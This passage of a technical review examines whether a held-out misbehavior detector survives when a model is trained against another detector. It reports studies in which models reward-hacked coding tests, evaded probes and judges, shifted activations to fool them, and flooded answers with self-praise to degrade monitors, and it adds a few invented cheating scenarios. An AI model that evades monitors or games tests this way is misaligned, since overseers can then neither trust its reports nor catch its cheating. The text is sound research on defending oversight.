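If the detectors swap roles, the slope becomes r·σ_A/σ_B, and the product of the two slopes is r². If r is 0.5 and one slope is 1.2, the other must be about 0.2. The slope from A to B can therefore be steep even when the slope from B to A is shallow. Aether Research measured an asymmetry of this general kind between strong and weak language-model detectors.

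Research on reward models, which score answers for quality, uses the same algebra. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) treats a proxy's score as the true ("gold") reward plus independent noise. Selecting answers by their proxy score then shifts the reward and the noise in proportion to their variances. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) likewise derives that, when the noise is normally distributed, the expected gold reward is a fixed multiple of the proxy reward.

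If noise were the only problem, the gold reward would keep rising with the proxy. *Scaling Laws* found that it did not always do so, so noise could not be the only problem. A developer can use the coupling slope in the same way. If B's score barely moves at first and then drops quickly while A's falls steadily, selection along a fixed line can't fully explain the pattern.

### How far a search can push an error

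Afrin and Shihab take a different approach and bound the damage instead of predicting it. Splitting each judge's score into truth, offset and error as before, they ask how much the score can flatter the output that a search selects. For K candidates, the expected error of the selected one is at most

√(2·v·log K),

where log is the natural logarithm. The bound assumes that errors average zero and that large ones are no more likely than under a normal distribution with variance v. Any constant offset adds to it.

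With v = 1, the bound is 3.0 for 100 candidates and 4.3 for 10,000. Squaring the number of candidates doubles log K, so the bound grows by a factor of √2. The bound is also loose, since the selected output's average overstatement never exceeded 56% of it in Afrin and Shihab's simulations with normal errors.

They prove the result for the average of several judges, where v depends on how correlated the errors are. If two detectors' errors each have variance 1 and have correlation ρ, their average has v = (1 + ρ)/2, so a search against the average has less error to exploit when ρ is low. The bound is less helpful for a held-out detector B, because the proof limits the largest error among all K candidates, regardless of how one is chosen. B's bound is therefore the same whether its errors are perfectly correlated with A's or uncorrelated.

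The theorem also extends to adaptive searches, in which earlier scores influence what the searcher tries next, provided the errors stay calibrated. This means that, given everything seen so far, the next candidate's error must still average zero and have equally thin tails. If a searcher notices that a reassuring comment lowers A's score and adds one to every later candidate, the next error no longer averages zero and the bound doesn't apply. Reinforcement learning also builds on earlier successes in this way, and Afrin and Shihab say that their result does not cover training in which calibration can fail.

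### When the initial correlation misleads

The straight line can fail in the part of the distribution that selection reaches. Suppose 2 in 1,000 cheats have a disguise that lowers both detectors' scores by six standard deviations, and the scores are otherwise independent. Across all cheats, the score correlation is only about 0.07 and B misses about 2.5%. Given these figures, the normal model predicts that if someone draws 1,000 cheats and keeps the one A scores lowest, B will miss it about 4% of the time. But the 1,000 include a disguised cheat about 86% of the time, and A almost always scores a disguised cheat lowest. B misses disguised cheats, so its actual miss rate after selection is about 86%. A score correlation, like the pairwise correlations in Chen's proof about joint failures, doesn't determine what happens in the extremes.

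Computing the correlation only among the cheats that A scores lowest would mislead the developer in the other direction, by making the link between the two scores look too weak. In the normal model with r = 0.51, B's score falls on average by 0.51 for each unit that A's falls, however low A's score is. Yet the correlation is only 0.24 among the 10% of cheats that A scores lowest, and 0.18 among the lowest 1%, because A's scores vary so little within these groups.

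*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) proves that, for a normally distributed goal and a noisy measure of it, the correlation between the two within the selected tail tends to zero, though extremely slowly. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) calls the normal case benign because the goal keeps rising even as the correlation disappears. It is not benign for a held-out detector B, because B's score keeps falling. The developer should plot B's average score against A's and look at the slope in the tail, not the correlation there.

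The effect also depends on the tails of the error distribution. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, compared light-tailed reward errors with heavy-tailed ones, where extreme values are much more common. With light tails, relaxing the penalty for moving away from the original model lets the best policies achieve ever higher true utility. With heavy tails, some policies obtain arbitrarily high reward but no more utility than the original model. They found that existing reward models were consistent with light tails.

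For detectors, heavy-tailed errors could help or hurt. If only A makes the extreme errors, strong pressure will favor outputs that only A misjudges, and B's score will hardly move. If the errors come from something both detectors respond to, B's score will fall along with A's, as in the disguise example.

#### Outputs unlike those measured before

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, worked out how little a correlation guarantees by itself. Their theorem concerns a proxy reward and a true reward, but the argument carries over to two detectors' scores. Suppose all the developer knows is that the scores have correlation r on the original outputs. If training lowers A's score by d standard deviations, the change in B's score lies within

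r·d ± √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − d²).

The first term is the selection model's prediction. The second is the largest deviation from that prediction that is consistent with r. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far the new mix of outputs has moved from the old one. It is the average, over the original outputs, of the squared relative change in each output's frequency.

For the best of 100, d is 2.5 and χ² is about 49. With r = 0.7, B's score could fall by as much as 6.4 standard deviations or rise by as much as 2.9. Even with r = 0.95, it could fall by anywhere from 0.3 to 4.4 standard deviations. The correlation alone doesn't narrow these ranges further, but most of the values in them require a strange relationship between the two scores, and the developer could rule out many of them by looking at the data.

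The formula assumes that the original model could have produced every output that the trained model produces. Liu and colleagues note that nothing constrains the true reward on outputs the original model could not have produced. Nothing would constrain B's score on those outputs either. A language model gives almost any text at least a tiny probability, so the divergence is usually finite, but it can be so large that the limit is useless.

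*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) shows optimization breaking a correlation in a traffic simulator. Under ordinary human driving, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes. When a policy controlling some of the cars was trained to maximize average speed, the correlation broke down and commutes became longer than under the original policy. The paper shows that penalizing chi-squared divergence from the original policy can prevent this. For the same reason, a developer who keeps the trained model close to the original can put more trust in how the detectors behaved beforehand.

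Such predictions can be weak. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) measured the distance between many proxy rewards and the true reward before optimization. Optimizing a more distant proxy tended to do more harm, but distance explained only about 8% of the variation in harm.

#### A feature that didn't vary

Two detectors can also rely on a feature that is constant in the initial data. Write x for the amount of reassuring text in an output, and suppose that

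A's score = u_A − w_A·x

B's score = u_B − w_B·x,

where u_A and u_B depend on everything else. If no known cheat contains reassuring text, x is always zero and contributes nothing to the correlation. The detectors look independent if u_A and u_B are. If the model then learns to add reassurance and changes nothing else, the coupling slope is w_B/w_A. With equal weights that is 1, even though the regression slope before training was 0.

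A feature that is merely rare causes nearly the same problem. For example, explanations after the code spread in Wong and colleagues' experiments. A developer could check for such features by adding them to known cheats and rescoring the edited cheats with both detectors.

#### Honest outputs that change too

The selection model follows only the scores of cheats, but a detector also has to give honest work lower scores. In one of Aether Research's runs, a model trained against a weak detector started to declare, hundreds of times per answer, that its code was perfect. The weak detectors' scores for its cheats dropped to zero. A stronger detector that read both the reasoning and the output still flagged the cheats, but it gave higher scores to the honest solutions, which contained similar claims, and its AUROC fell from 0.996 to 0.810.

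The average gap between its scores for cheats and honest solutions fell from 3.75 standard deviations to 1.25. The coupling slope on cheats would not have shown this, because the scores that changed were for honest code. A developer therefore has to score a fresh sample of honest outputs, as well as cheats, during training.

### Zero joint misses and two failures, many joint misses and a survivor

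Two invented cases show how far apart static independence and survival can be.

Suppose a developer tests detectors A and B on 1,000 known cheats. A reads the code and misses 60 of them, and B reads the reasoning and misses 40. No cheat gets past both, so the joint miss rate is zero and the error correlation is slightly negative. However, both detectors give much lower scores to outputs that contain a note that the user approved the change to the tests, and none of the 1,000 cheats contains such a note.

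Now the developer trains the model against A. Sooner or later the model writes the note when it cheats, A doesn't flag the cheat, and the full reward makes the note more likely next time. By the end of training, every cheat comes with a note, and both detectors miss nearly all the cheats.

The note can start out extremely rare. If it accompanied one cheat in 10,000, a set of 1,000 known cheats would have about a 90% chance of containing no example. Training draws many more samples. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, generated 64 responses at each of 720 training steps, or about 46,000 per run. A model that cheated in every response of such a run would write the note four or five times even if training did nothing to encourage it.

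In the second case, A and B each miss 400 of 1,000 cheats, and 300 get past both. B catches only 25% of A's misses, and the error correlation is 0.58. Any sensible selection rule would reject this pair. Both detectors tend to miss cheats on the same puzzles, but the model can't tell from a puzzle whether it is one of them, and nothing the model writes affects whether a cheat gets caught.

The model earns 1 point for passing the tests and loses 1 if A flags it. Cheating always passes the tests, but A flags it 60% of the time, so it earns 0.4 points on average. With a little practice, the model can solve 90% of the puzzles honestly, which earns about 0.9. Training therefore moves it toward honest work, until perhaps 1% of its outputs are cheats. The remaining cheats look like the old ones, and B still catches 60% of them.

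The pairs differ in how the model can learn to respond to A. In the first, the model controls a feature that lowers A's score, and B happens to respond to the same feature. In the second, the model can't make its cheating harder to detect, and honesty earns more reward. A table of which detector missed which cheat shows neither fact. The second case also depends on the model being able to solve enough of the puzzles. If it could solve only 30% of them, cheating would earn more reward than honesty despite the penalty.

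### Selection, reinforcement learning and gradients through A

Developers can put pressure on A in several ways, and each one breaks different assumptions of the selection model:

| Method | What changes | Assumption at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the best of K by A's score | Which existing outputs the developer keeps | B's expected score follows a straight line in A's |
| Reinforcement learning on A's score | Also how often the model produces each output, honest or not | The line stays in place, and honest outputs stay the same |
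| Gradients through A | Also the activations that A reads | A given text keeps the same score |

Best-of-K selection is the only kind of pressure on the first detector for which measurements made before training can be enough. It doesn't change the model's weights, so the relationship between the two detectors' scores can't change either. With a moderate K, selection also rarely finds tricks that occur much less often than once in K samples. The developer mainly needs enough known cheats to check whether the relationship between the scores stays linear in the tail.

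Reinforcement learning begins in much the same way, by making outputs that scored well more likely. The *Scaling Laws* paper found that under both best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning, proxy scores grew roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence, another measure of how far a model's outputs have moved. But in reinforcement learning each new batch comes from the updated model, so a trick that occurred once in 10,000 outputs can soon occur in half of them. The original regression line then describes outputs that the model has largely stopped producing.

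How the developer uses A's verdict also matters. *Steering RL Training* compared penalizing flagged samples with screening them out of training. Penalties reduced reward hacking more, but with less accurate detectors they also hurt coding performance more. Some models learned to exploit flaws in the detectors.

The third method is possible when A is a probe on the trained model's own activations. The developer can then compute how a small change to the weights would change A's score, and adjust the weights directly. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, split the resulting gradient into two parts:

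gradient of the expected penalty = E[A(y)·∇log p(y)] + E[∇A(y)].

Here y is an output, p(y) is the model's probability of producing it, and A(y) is the penalty based on A's score. The first part changes which outputs the model produces, while the second changes the score of a fixed output. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses only the first part, whether A is a probe or a separate language model reading text. A probe's score for a fixed text can still drift as the weights change, but training doesn't directly optimize for this.

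The second part has no immediate effect on a detector B that reads only text, because it lowers A's score without changing any text. If B is another probe on the same activations, the effect depends on something the score correlation doesn't measure. As a simplified example, suppose the activations have two uncorrelated coordinates, z₁ with variance 1 and z₂ with variance 2. A's score is z₁ + z₂ and B's is 2z₁ − z₂. The covariance of the scores is 2 − 2 = 0, so across known cheats the detectors look unrelated. The quickest way to lower A's score is to lower both coordinates equally. If each falls by 1, A's score falls by 2 and B's by 1, a coupling slope of 0.5 where the regression slope predicts 0. What counts here is the angle between the two probes' directions, not how their scores happened to vary together. (Real training adjusts weights, not activations, so this is only a rough guide.)

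Ustaomeroglu and Qu compared the two ways of training with a probe-like detector, using the open model GPT-OSS-20B and programming tasks whose tests it could cheat. They fitted the detector before the model learned to cheat, then kept it frozen. In one set of runs, the detector's scores only changed the reward. In the other, gradients flowed through the detector into the model. They ran each setting with three random seeds.

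When the detector only changed the reward, cheating stayed near zero in all three runs, and the models solved more held-out problems honestly than models trained without the detector. That is roughly what happens in the second invented case, though with a much better detector. When gradients flowed through the detector, cheating stayed low for about 300 steps and then returned in all three runs. A variant with a different output layer kept cheating low in two of three runs.

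The researchers then fed the same 553 labeled responses, 278 of them cheats, through the trained models. The detector still flagged nearly all the cheats when the model had been trained on the reward alone, but none when it had been trained with gradients through the detector. Since the text was identical, the change must have come from the model's activations. Yet the original detector still ranked tokens from cheating passages above others almost perfectly, with an AUROC of about 0.99, so resetting the threshold might have restored detection. This test used supplied text, however, and new cheats written by the trained models themselves might have been harder to detect.

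Fel and colleagues found a similar difference in their reward-hacking experiments. The original probe remained largely reliable when no gradient flowed through its score. When gradients did flow through it, the probe degraded substantially, even where cheating had been suppressed. However, a linear probe refitted to the trained model could detect the concept again.

Refitting a linear probe at the same layer doesn't always work. Fel and colleagues erased the linear trace of a photograph's background at one layer of an image classifier. At that layer, the original linear probe's AUROC fell to 0.44, and a refitted one reached only 0.59. A nonlinear probe stayed above 0.98, and linear probes worked again within two layers. A developer who sends gradients through a linear probe therefore has some reason to choose a nonlinear probe, or one at a later layer, as detector B.

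## What happens to the second detector during training against the first

Once training against A has begun, a developer can measure its effect on B instead of predicting it. The developer scores the model's new outputs with B, keeps those scores out of the reward, and watches how they change. This works only if the developer has another way to tell which outputs are cheats.

### Evasion, degradation and d′

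Evasion shows in the scores of cheats alone. The developer compares the average suspicion score that B gives to cheats before and after training, or counts how many cheats B now misses at its old threshold. Degradation also depends on honest outputs, since B can separate the two groups only if their scores differ. Aether Research measured it with d′ ("d prime"), the distance between the groups in standard deviations:

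d′ = (average score of cheats − average score of honest outputs) / standard deviation within each group.

If the scores in both groups are normally distributed with the same spread, d′ and AUROC can each be calculated from the other. An AUROC of 0.9 corresponds to a d′ of 1.8, and 0.99 to 3.3. At a d′ of 0, the detector does no better than chance.

Suppose B's scores have a standard deviation of 0.1 in each group and its threshold is 0.6. Two training runs could then affect B in very different ways:

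| | Average score, cheats | Average score, honest | d′ | Misses at old threshold | False alarms at old threshold | Misses if a new threshold allows 2.3% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.8 | 0.4 | 4 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Evasion only | 0.5 | 0.1 | 4 | 84% | about 0% | 2.3% |
| Degradation only | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1 | 2.3% | 84% | 84% |

Setting a new threshold after the evasion run fully restores B's performance. After the degradation run, B still catches nearly every cheat at its old threshold, but it also flags most honest work, and any threshold that avoids this misses most cheats.

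Neither measure shows whether B did its job, which was to reveal that the finished model cheats. B can do that without catching most of the cheats. Suppose the model cheats on 60% of its outputs, B catches only 30% of those cheats, and B flags 5% of honest outputs. B then flags 20% of all the model's outputs, four times the rate for an honest model, and the developer would notice. So a more practical approach is to take the training runs that end in a cheating model and measure the share in which B would have failed to expose it. Aether Research says it may switch to a measure like this.

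Averages over runs can hide such failures. If B's average score for cheats falls by 0.1 across ten runs, the score may have fallen by 0.1 in every run, which is probably harmless, or by 1.0 in one run and not at all in the others. Counting failed runs distinguishes the two cases but requires many runs, because ten successes out of ten are as weak evidence here as they were for known cheats.

### Why the truth must come from behavior

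All of these measures depend on knowing which outputs are cheats, even though training has rewarded the model for cheats that look innocent. As before training, the labels must come from something other than A and B. In programming tasks, the developer can show the model one test, hide others, and count a solution as a cheat if it passes the visible test but fails a hidden one.

In *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), Anwar, Bakker and colleagues trained a small model to pass the visible tests while evading a detector that read its reasoning. Hidden tests showed that the model often cheated. A frozen detector reading the same reasoning flagged 1.4% of the cheating outputs and 2.9% of the others, so a flag was, if anything, weak evidence of honesty.

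Hidden tests can also mislabel solutions, because an honest solution with a bug can pass the visible test and fail a hidden one, and a thorough enough cheat can pass them all. Lies are much harder to label, because a model trained to claim something false is lying only if it still believes the truth. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found little evidence of such beliefs in most of seven families of models that other researchers had built to study hidden behavior.

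The researchers therefore trained 13 models to give answers that contradicted the beliefs stated in their private reasoning. When the original models were told to lie, detectors based on activations or token probabilities had reached a median balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on lies and on honest answers) of 0.81 to 0.85. On the trained models, that fell to between 0.50 and 0.65, where 0.5 is chance, even though nobody had trained those models against the detectors. A held-out detector can fail on a newly trained model without any pressure from A, so an experiment on spillover needs control runs with no detector in the reward.

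### The same score for 9% and 94% cheating

A developer without hidden tests might judge the outcome by A's own score. Zhou and Tao (2026), in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, tested how well that works. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on programming problems with one visible test, using three detectors in turn and three random seeds for each.

Two of the detectors estimated how early in its reasoning the model settles on its final code. A model that is going to copy the expected result into its program can settle almost at once, while a real solution usually takes some working out. Zhou and Tao cut the reasoning short, had a frozen copy of the model answer from there, and checked whether that answer matched the model's final one. They did this at five points for one detector and at one point for the other. The third detector was a linear probe. Before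 training, the three had AUROCs between 0.73 and 0.78.

The share of final outputs that passed the visible test but failed a hidden one was:

| Detector used in training | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early commitment, five cuts | 16% | 94% | 88% |
| Early commitment, one cut | 93% | 13% | 9% |
| Linear probe | 95% | 97% | 96% |

In all six runs against an early-commitment detector, the median suspicion score at the end of training was exactly zero, including one run where the model cheated on 9% of its outputs and one where it cheated on 94%. The mean was no more informative. Of the three runs against the one-cut detector, the one with the most cheating had the lowest mean score, 0.020, compared with 0.127 and 0.154 in the other two.

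The probe's score was almost zero from the first recorded step, so it barely affected training, and those three runs came out much like the run with no detector, which ended at 98%. Zhou and Tao had validated the probe on activations at the end of the code, but during training its score came from activations slightly later, after an added exchange in which the model said it had been truthful.

Three runs per detector are too few to estimate how often cheating takes over or to say which detector is better. The labels are also rough. In one high-cheating run, 86 of the 113 outputs counted as cheats were not plain copies of the visible test's answer, and Zhou and Tao did not establish what they were. But the runs for each detector differed only in their random seed, so chance alone can determine whether there is much cheating for B to find. If only one model is trained against A and B appears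 to survive, that model may have cheated too little to test B.

These runs also show a problem with resetting B's threshold after training. The developer needs honest outputs from the trained model to know how high B scores them, but in five of the six runs where cheating took over, only one of the 128 final outputs passed both the visible and the hidden tests.

### What decides between honesty and concealment

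Zhou and Tao adapted their task from *The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque, Heimersheim, Gleave and Cundy, 2026), which studied when training against a deception probe makes a model honest and when the model keeps cheating but hides it. According to Zhou and Tao, the outcome depended jointly on the strength of the detector, the size of its penalty, and how strongly training penalized drift from the original model.

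The drift penalty grows with the KL divergence between the outputs of the trained model and those of the original. When it was small, cheating and evasion of the probe were both common. Honesty appeared when the drift penalty and the detector penalty were high enough. (A later paper that shares two authors with the *Atlas* summarizes the result a little differently, as enough of either one preventing concealment.)

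A plausible explanation is that the penalties change which strategy earns the most reward. A heavy detector penalty outweighs the reward for open cheating, so the model can either solve the problems or find cheats that the detector misses, which are few if the detector is strong. A drift penalty reduces the reward for those cheats if they look very unlike anything the original model would write. Zhou and Tao used a drift coefficient of 0.0001, which was at the permissive end of the *Atlas* experiments, so their high rates of cheating may not carry over to more tightly constrained training.

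Findings differ somewhat on when a model will also change its activations to evade a probe. Wong and colleagues found that an ordinary reward penalty was enough, with no gradients flowing through the probe, and they present this result as contrary to the *Atlas*. They compared the probe's scores on the trained model's activations with its scores on the original model's for the same text. In every run with a probe penalty, the model first learned to cheat in text that the probe misjudged from the start, and its activations shifted only after cheating had become the dominant behavior. In Ustaomeroglu and Qu's experiments, a frozen detector kept working when it affected only the reward, but cheating never took hold in those runs. The difference may depend on whether the model finds, early on, a way to cheat that increases its reward.

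### Aether Research's experiments on held-out detectors

The *Atlas* also provided the task for the Aether Research study, the most direct test so far of what happens to B. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on programming problems and rewarded it with

reward = (1 if the visible test passes, otherwise 0) − λ × (A's suspicion score, from 0 to 1).

A small length penalty also favored cheats, which tend to be short. In runs where the model stayed honest, it solved at most about 60% of the problems, so a cheat earned more than honest work if A gave it a low enough suspicion score. Many runs used λ = 1, where a cheat needed a suspicion score below about 0.4 to earn more than honest work at its best. Other runs used λ = 0.5, where even a cheat with the maximum suspicion score earned half a point, which is more than honest work earned when the model solved fewer than half the problems. A third group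 raised λ gradually from 0 to 1, and the control runs had no detector penalty.

Four of the six detectors used language models, a weak one (Haiku 3) and a strong one (Deepseek-chat). Each model had one version that read only the output and another that also read the reasoning. The other two detectors were linear probes, one trained to recognize deception in other kinds of data and the other trained on human-written honest solutions and cheats for these same problems.

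The researchers computed the probe scores by running the trained model's text through a frozen copy of the original model and reading the activations there. Any change in a probe's performance therefore came from changes in what the trained model wrote. This allows a fair comparison with the text-reading detectors, but it also means the study did not test the kind of activation shift that Wong and colleagues observed.

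The term for a change in a held-out detector caused by training on another one is feedback spillover. Aether Research took the term from earlier work and found that spillover ran in both directions between language models and probes:

| Used in training | Change in the suspicion that other detectors gave to cheats | Change in the other detectors' d′, compared with the control |
|---|---|---|
| Strong language model | Large relative to the strong model's own tiny drop | Mostly a gain |
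| Weak language model | Large drop for the same model's other version, mild drop for probes | A loss for the probes |
| Probe | Perhaps a small drop for weak language models, but the interval includes zero | A clear loss for all the language models |

The comparison with the control matters because most detectors lost a little d′ even when the reward did not penalize suspicion. This is probably because the model's outputs changed as it cheated more.

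In the bottom row, training against a probe barely made cheats look less suspicious to the language models, but it clearly reduced the models' ability to tell cheats from honest code. Both can happen because, as the researchers point out, detectors often degraded by becoming more suspicious of honest answers. The intervals are wide, and the researchers have no explanation for some of the pattern, such as why the detector used in training sometimes degraded less than the held-out ones.

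The strong language model was very hard to evade. The model trained against it adopted cheating only when the penalty was very low, and the few cheats that lowered the detector's score often scored 0.9 instead of 1.0. This training also left most of the other detectors better at separating cheats from honest code. This is the most encouraging result in the study for a developer choosing what to train against, but the trained model had only 8 billion parameters, and a more capable one might find cheats that it could not.

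#### The coupling slopes

Aether Research estimated the coupling slopes by regression across runs. When A was the strong language model, the slope toward the weak one was about 1 or more. When A was the weak model, the slopes toward other detectors were much smaller. In one example, the weak model's score fell by 0.1 and a probe's fell by 0.011, a slope of 0.11. The researchers did not compare these slopes with the regression slopes they would have predicted from scores collected before training.

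The asymmetry makes sense, because a cheat good enough to fool the stronger detector will usually fool the weaker one too. But the steep slopes come from small changes in the scores. If A's score falls from 1.0 to 0.9 and B's falls from 0.9 to 0.75, the slope is 1.5. That doesn't show what would happen to B's score if A's fell to 0.2, and A's score didn't get close to 0.2 in any run.

Slopes can describe changes in d′ as well as changes in average suspicion. Aether Research found that the detectors' average suspicion scores tended to move together more than their d′ values did, though the researchers were unsure how seriously to take this. If the finding holds up, a held-out detector is more likely to be evaded than degraded, and a new threshold would often restore its performance.

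#### A run in which every detector got worse

In the run where the model kept praising its own code, the detector used in training was the weak language model that read both reasoning and output. The other five detectors were held out, and all of them lost some ability to distinguish cheats from honest code. The held-out weak model and the probes both ended at a d′ of zero, because the weak model stopped rating cheats as suspicious, while the probes came to rate everything as suspicious.

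The strong language model that read both reasoning and output ended at an AUROC of 0.810. If its scores are roughly normal with equal spread, the share of cheats it caught at a 5% false-alarm rate fell from 98% to 35%. It still gave cheats high scores, though, so a developer using the old threshold would have seen a great many flags and known to investigate the model.

#### How much the study can support

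Aether Research trained one model a few dozen times in one environment, with the runs spread over several detectors and penalty settings. Most comparisons include only runs in which cheating exceeded 10% of outputs at some point. That is reasonable for studying evasion, but the results therefore show what happens to B once A has failed to prevent cheating, not how often A fails.

The researchers advise against relying on any single slope. They are more confident that evading a strong language model also hurts a weak one, and that training against one language model hurts other language models more than it hurts probes. They say they could not have predicted before the experiments whether training against language models would help or harm the probes, or the reverse. They conclude that training against language models and checking with probes will often be fine, but that a company doing this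 should measure the risk instead of assuming that the probes are independent.

### Held-out judges that failed together

Wong and colleagues report a less encouraging result for language models from different developers. They took three runs in which Qwen3-4B had trained against a judge based on Qwen3 235B, and scored the outputs with three judges that had not been used in training. The Qwen judge's accuracy had fallen by 43%. Accuracy fell by 34% for DeepSeek V4 Flash, 33% for Kimi K2.5 and 30% for GLM 5.1, which is roughly 70% to 80% of the Qwen judge's drop.

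The drop in accuracy somewhat exaggerates the damage, because accuracy depends on the mix of cheats and honest solutions. Before training, GLM 5.1 caught 67% of cheats and passed 96% of honest solutions, for an overall accuracy of 85%. If nearly every output became a cheat, its accuracy would drop to 67% even if it caught cheats at the same rate as before. That could explain more than half of GLM's loss, but only a small part of the losses of Kimi and DeepSeek, which caught 87% and 84% of cheats before training. Evasion of the Qwen judge therefore probably transferred to them.

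Two factors might explain why these judges did so much worse than Aether Research's strong detector, which usually kept giving high scores to cheats that fooled a weaker one. All four of Wong and colleagues' judges used the same prompt, which may have given them similar weaknesses. The judge used in training was also probably closer in ability to the others than Aether's weak detector was to its strong one. Wong and colleagues suggest that stronger judges or different prompts might have avoided the result. With three runs, the 95% interval for GLM's loss is 12% to 48%.

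Wong and colleagues trained five probes on the same data, each at a different depth of Qwen3-4B, and used only the layer 22 probe in the reward. For a given text, training against that probe lowered the scores at layer 22 and, to a lesser extent, at layer 18. The scores at layer 9 hardly changed, and those at layers 27 and 35 rose slightly. A developer could therefore hold out a probe several layers away from A. This protects only against shifting activations, though. If the text changes so that the cheating is less apparent, probes at every layer may be affected.

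### New probes for a trained model

Instead of keeping an old probe, the developer can fit a new one to the finished model. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) supports this approach. The paper trained models to be less harmful or more honest by sending gradients through probes on their activations. When the probes stayed frozen, the models quickly moved their activations to the safe side of the probes' boundary and kept behaving badly. Updating the probes after each training step improved the behavior. In both the harmfulness and the honesty experiments, a new probe trained after these updates reached about the same AUROC as one trained on the original model. This is evidence against Nanda's worry that repeated updates would push a model toward representations that no probe can read.

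Fel and colleagues revisited the harmfulness experiment and got better results with a detector that never changed. They computed a score from a fixed direction in the activations of a frozen copy of the original model and used it only as a reward. At the same level of general usefulness, their models were less harmful than those trained with continuously updated probes, and their harmful behavior was easier to monitor afterward. The two findings are compatible, because a model can change a frozen copy's activations only by changing the text it writes.

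A new probe differs from a held-out detector because the developer has to fit it on labeled examples. If the model now misbehaves in ways that aren't in the examples, the probe may have a high AUROC on the examples and still miss the new behavior. Reasoning-based detection can also partly recover. Anwar and colleagues trained their evasive model further, rewarding reasoning that was informative about the output, without using any detector or behavioral labels. The share of cheats that the frozen detector caught rose from 1.4% to 37.4%, with a false alarm rate of 3.9%.

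### Lie detectors that only choose the labeler

A detector can influence training without being part of the reward. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, used a linear probe to decide who judged each response. Responses the probe flagged went to a simulated expert who preferred the truth. The rest went to a cheap labeler who preferred lies the probe had missed. These judgments were used to train a reward model, which was then used to train the language model.

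This indirect route still puts pressure on the detector, since undetected lies earn the most. With the probe set to catch 99% of lies during labeling, the share of the trained model's responses that were undetected lies was 34% for a model with 1 billion parameters and 14% for one with 405 billion. The trend is favorable, but even at the largest size about one response in seven was a lie that got past the detector. (The researchers used a separate fixed threshold for this final measurement.)

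The researchers had scored the trained models' responses using the original model's activations, so they checked whether retraining the probe on the new activations would change the results. The rates of undetected deception stayed the same, within the variation between seeds. Shifting activations therefore do not seem to be why the probe missed these lies. This should worry a developer who plans to train against one probe and use a fresh probe of the same kind as the first for B.

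A detector of a different type might have caught the remaining lies, but Hollinsworth and colleagues tested only probes. They also found that a probe needs training data similar to the responses it will judge. When they fitted probes for the Qwen models on a different dataset and set them to catch 90% of lies, the probes flagged more than 30% of truthful responses. If B has the same problem, the developer will find out only by testing it on honest outputs from the model being trained.

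### How often to consult the held-out detector

B stays held out only while its scores have no influence on the model. A developer who checks B once, at the end of training, keeps it held out but may learn of a problem only after spending the whole budget. Aether Research found that detectors tended to degrade gradually during training, so a few checks along the way would improve the chance of noticing. Joshua Clymer, whose proposal helped prompt the study, considers it plausible that a few training steps can do only limited damage to a detector and that making it useless might take hundreds.

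The timing of a check also matters. In Zhou and Tao's nine runs against a detector, cheating took over in six, at steps 28, 40, 49, 54, 58 and 96 out of 120. Even a perfect detector would have found nothing unusual in any of them at step 25, and a check at step 70 would have caught five and missed the last. Ustaomeroglu and Qu likewise saw cheating return after about 300 steps of apparent success, so passing an early check doesn't show that the rest of a run will be free of cheating.

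The problem starts when the developer acts on B's results. If B raises an alarm and the developer changes the penalty or the data and tries again until B stops raising alarms, the developer is selecting for models that B passes, some of which will be cheating in ways that B misses. This selection pressure is far weaker than in reinforcement learning, where A may score tens of thousands of outputs in a single run, but it accumulates with each attempt.

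A pass on B can quickly become less reassuring as failed attempts accumulate. Suppose B passes every honest model and 10% of cheating ones. The developer doesn't know whether the training method is good, producing honest models half the time, or bad, producing only cheating ones, and considers the two equally likely. If the first model passes B, the probability that it cheats is 23%. If the first five models fail and the sixth passes, the probability that the sixth cheats is 87%. The five failures are strong evidence that the method is bad, and a bad method will eventually produce a cheating model that passes B by chance.

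Discarding failed runs is acceptable only if the developer counts them. MacDermott's argument for validation assumes that the developer moves on to a different idea after a failure and knows how often such ideas work. Making small adjustments to the same method in response to each of B's verdicts is closer to training on B.

The developer can reduce this problem by deciding before training when to run B and what result will end the run. Saving checkpoints also helps, because the developer can run B on them after training to find when it began to fail, without influencing the training. Zhou and Tao kept no intermediate checkpoints or raw scores from their early-commitment detectors, so they could report only the final scores. If the developer needs to make changes during training, a separate detector can guide those changes, with B kept for the final check. That detector then counts as part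 of the training signal, so B has to be independent of it as well as of A.

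## Which measurement taken before training predicts survival

Aether Research considered it plausible that detectors with different blind spots before training also hold up better under training, but nobody seems to have tested this. The closest test is Wong and colleagues' experiment with three held-out judges, but all three lost almost the same amount of accuracy, so there was hardly any difference between them to predict.

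Most of the relevant evidence comes from reward models and from answer judges, which decide whether an answer is correct. A judge that accepts a wrong answer makes much the same error as a detector that misses a cheat. There are six obvious candidates for a predictor:

| Measured before training | What researchers have tested | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Joint miss rate | How it behaves on fixed cases | Whether pairs with few joint misses before training have few afterward |
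| Conditional detection probability | How it behaves on fixed cases | Whether it predicts B's catch rate on cheats learned in training |
| Score correlation | Whether it helps in choosing panels for fixed cases, and how it changes during training | Whether it predicts the coupling slope |
| B's catch rate on cases found against A | Whether errors that training finds against one judge fool another | Whether a search before training finds the errors that training will find |
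| B's own accuracy | Whether it predicts how deeply training fools a judge that gives the reward | Whether it predicts survival when the judge is held out |
| Whether A and B read the same evidence | Spillover between text-reading detectors and probes, and the effect of shared pretraining on reward models | Its effect on misbehavior detectors of equal accuracy |

### Accuracy before training

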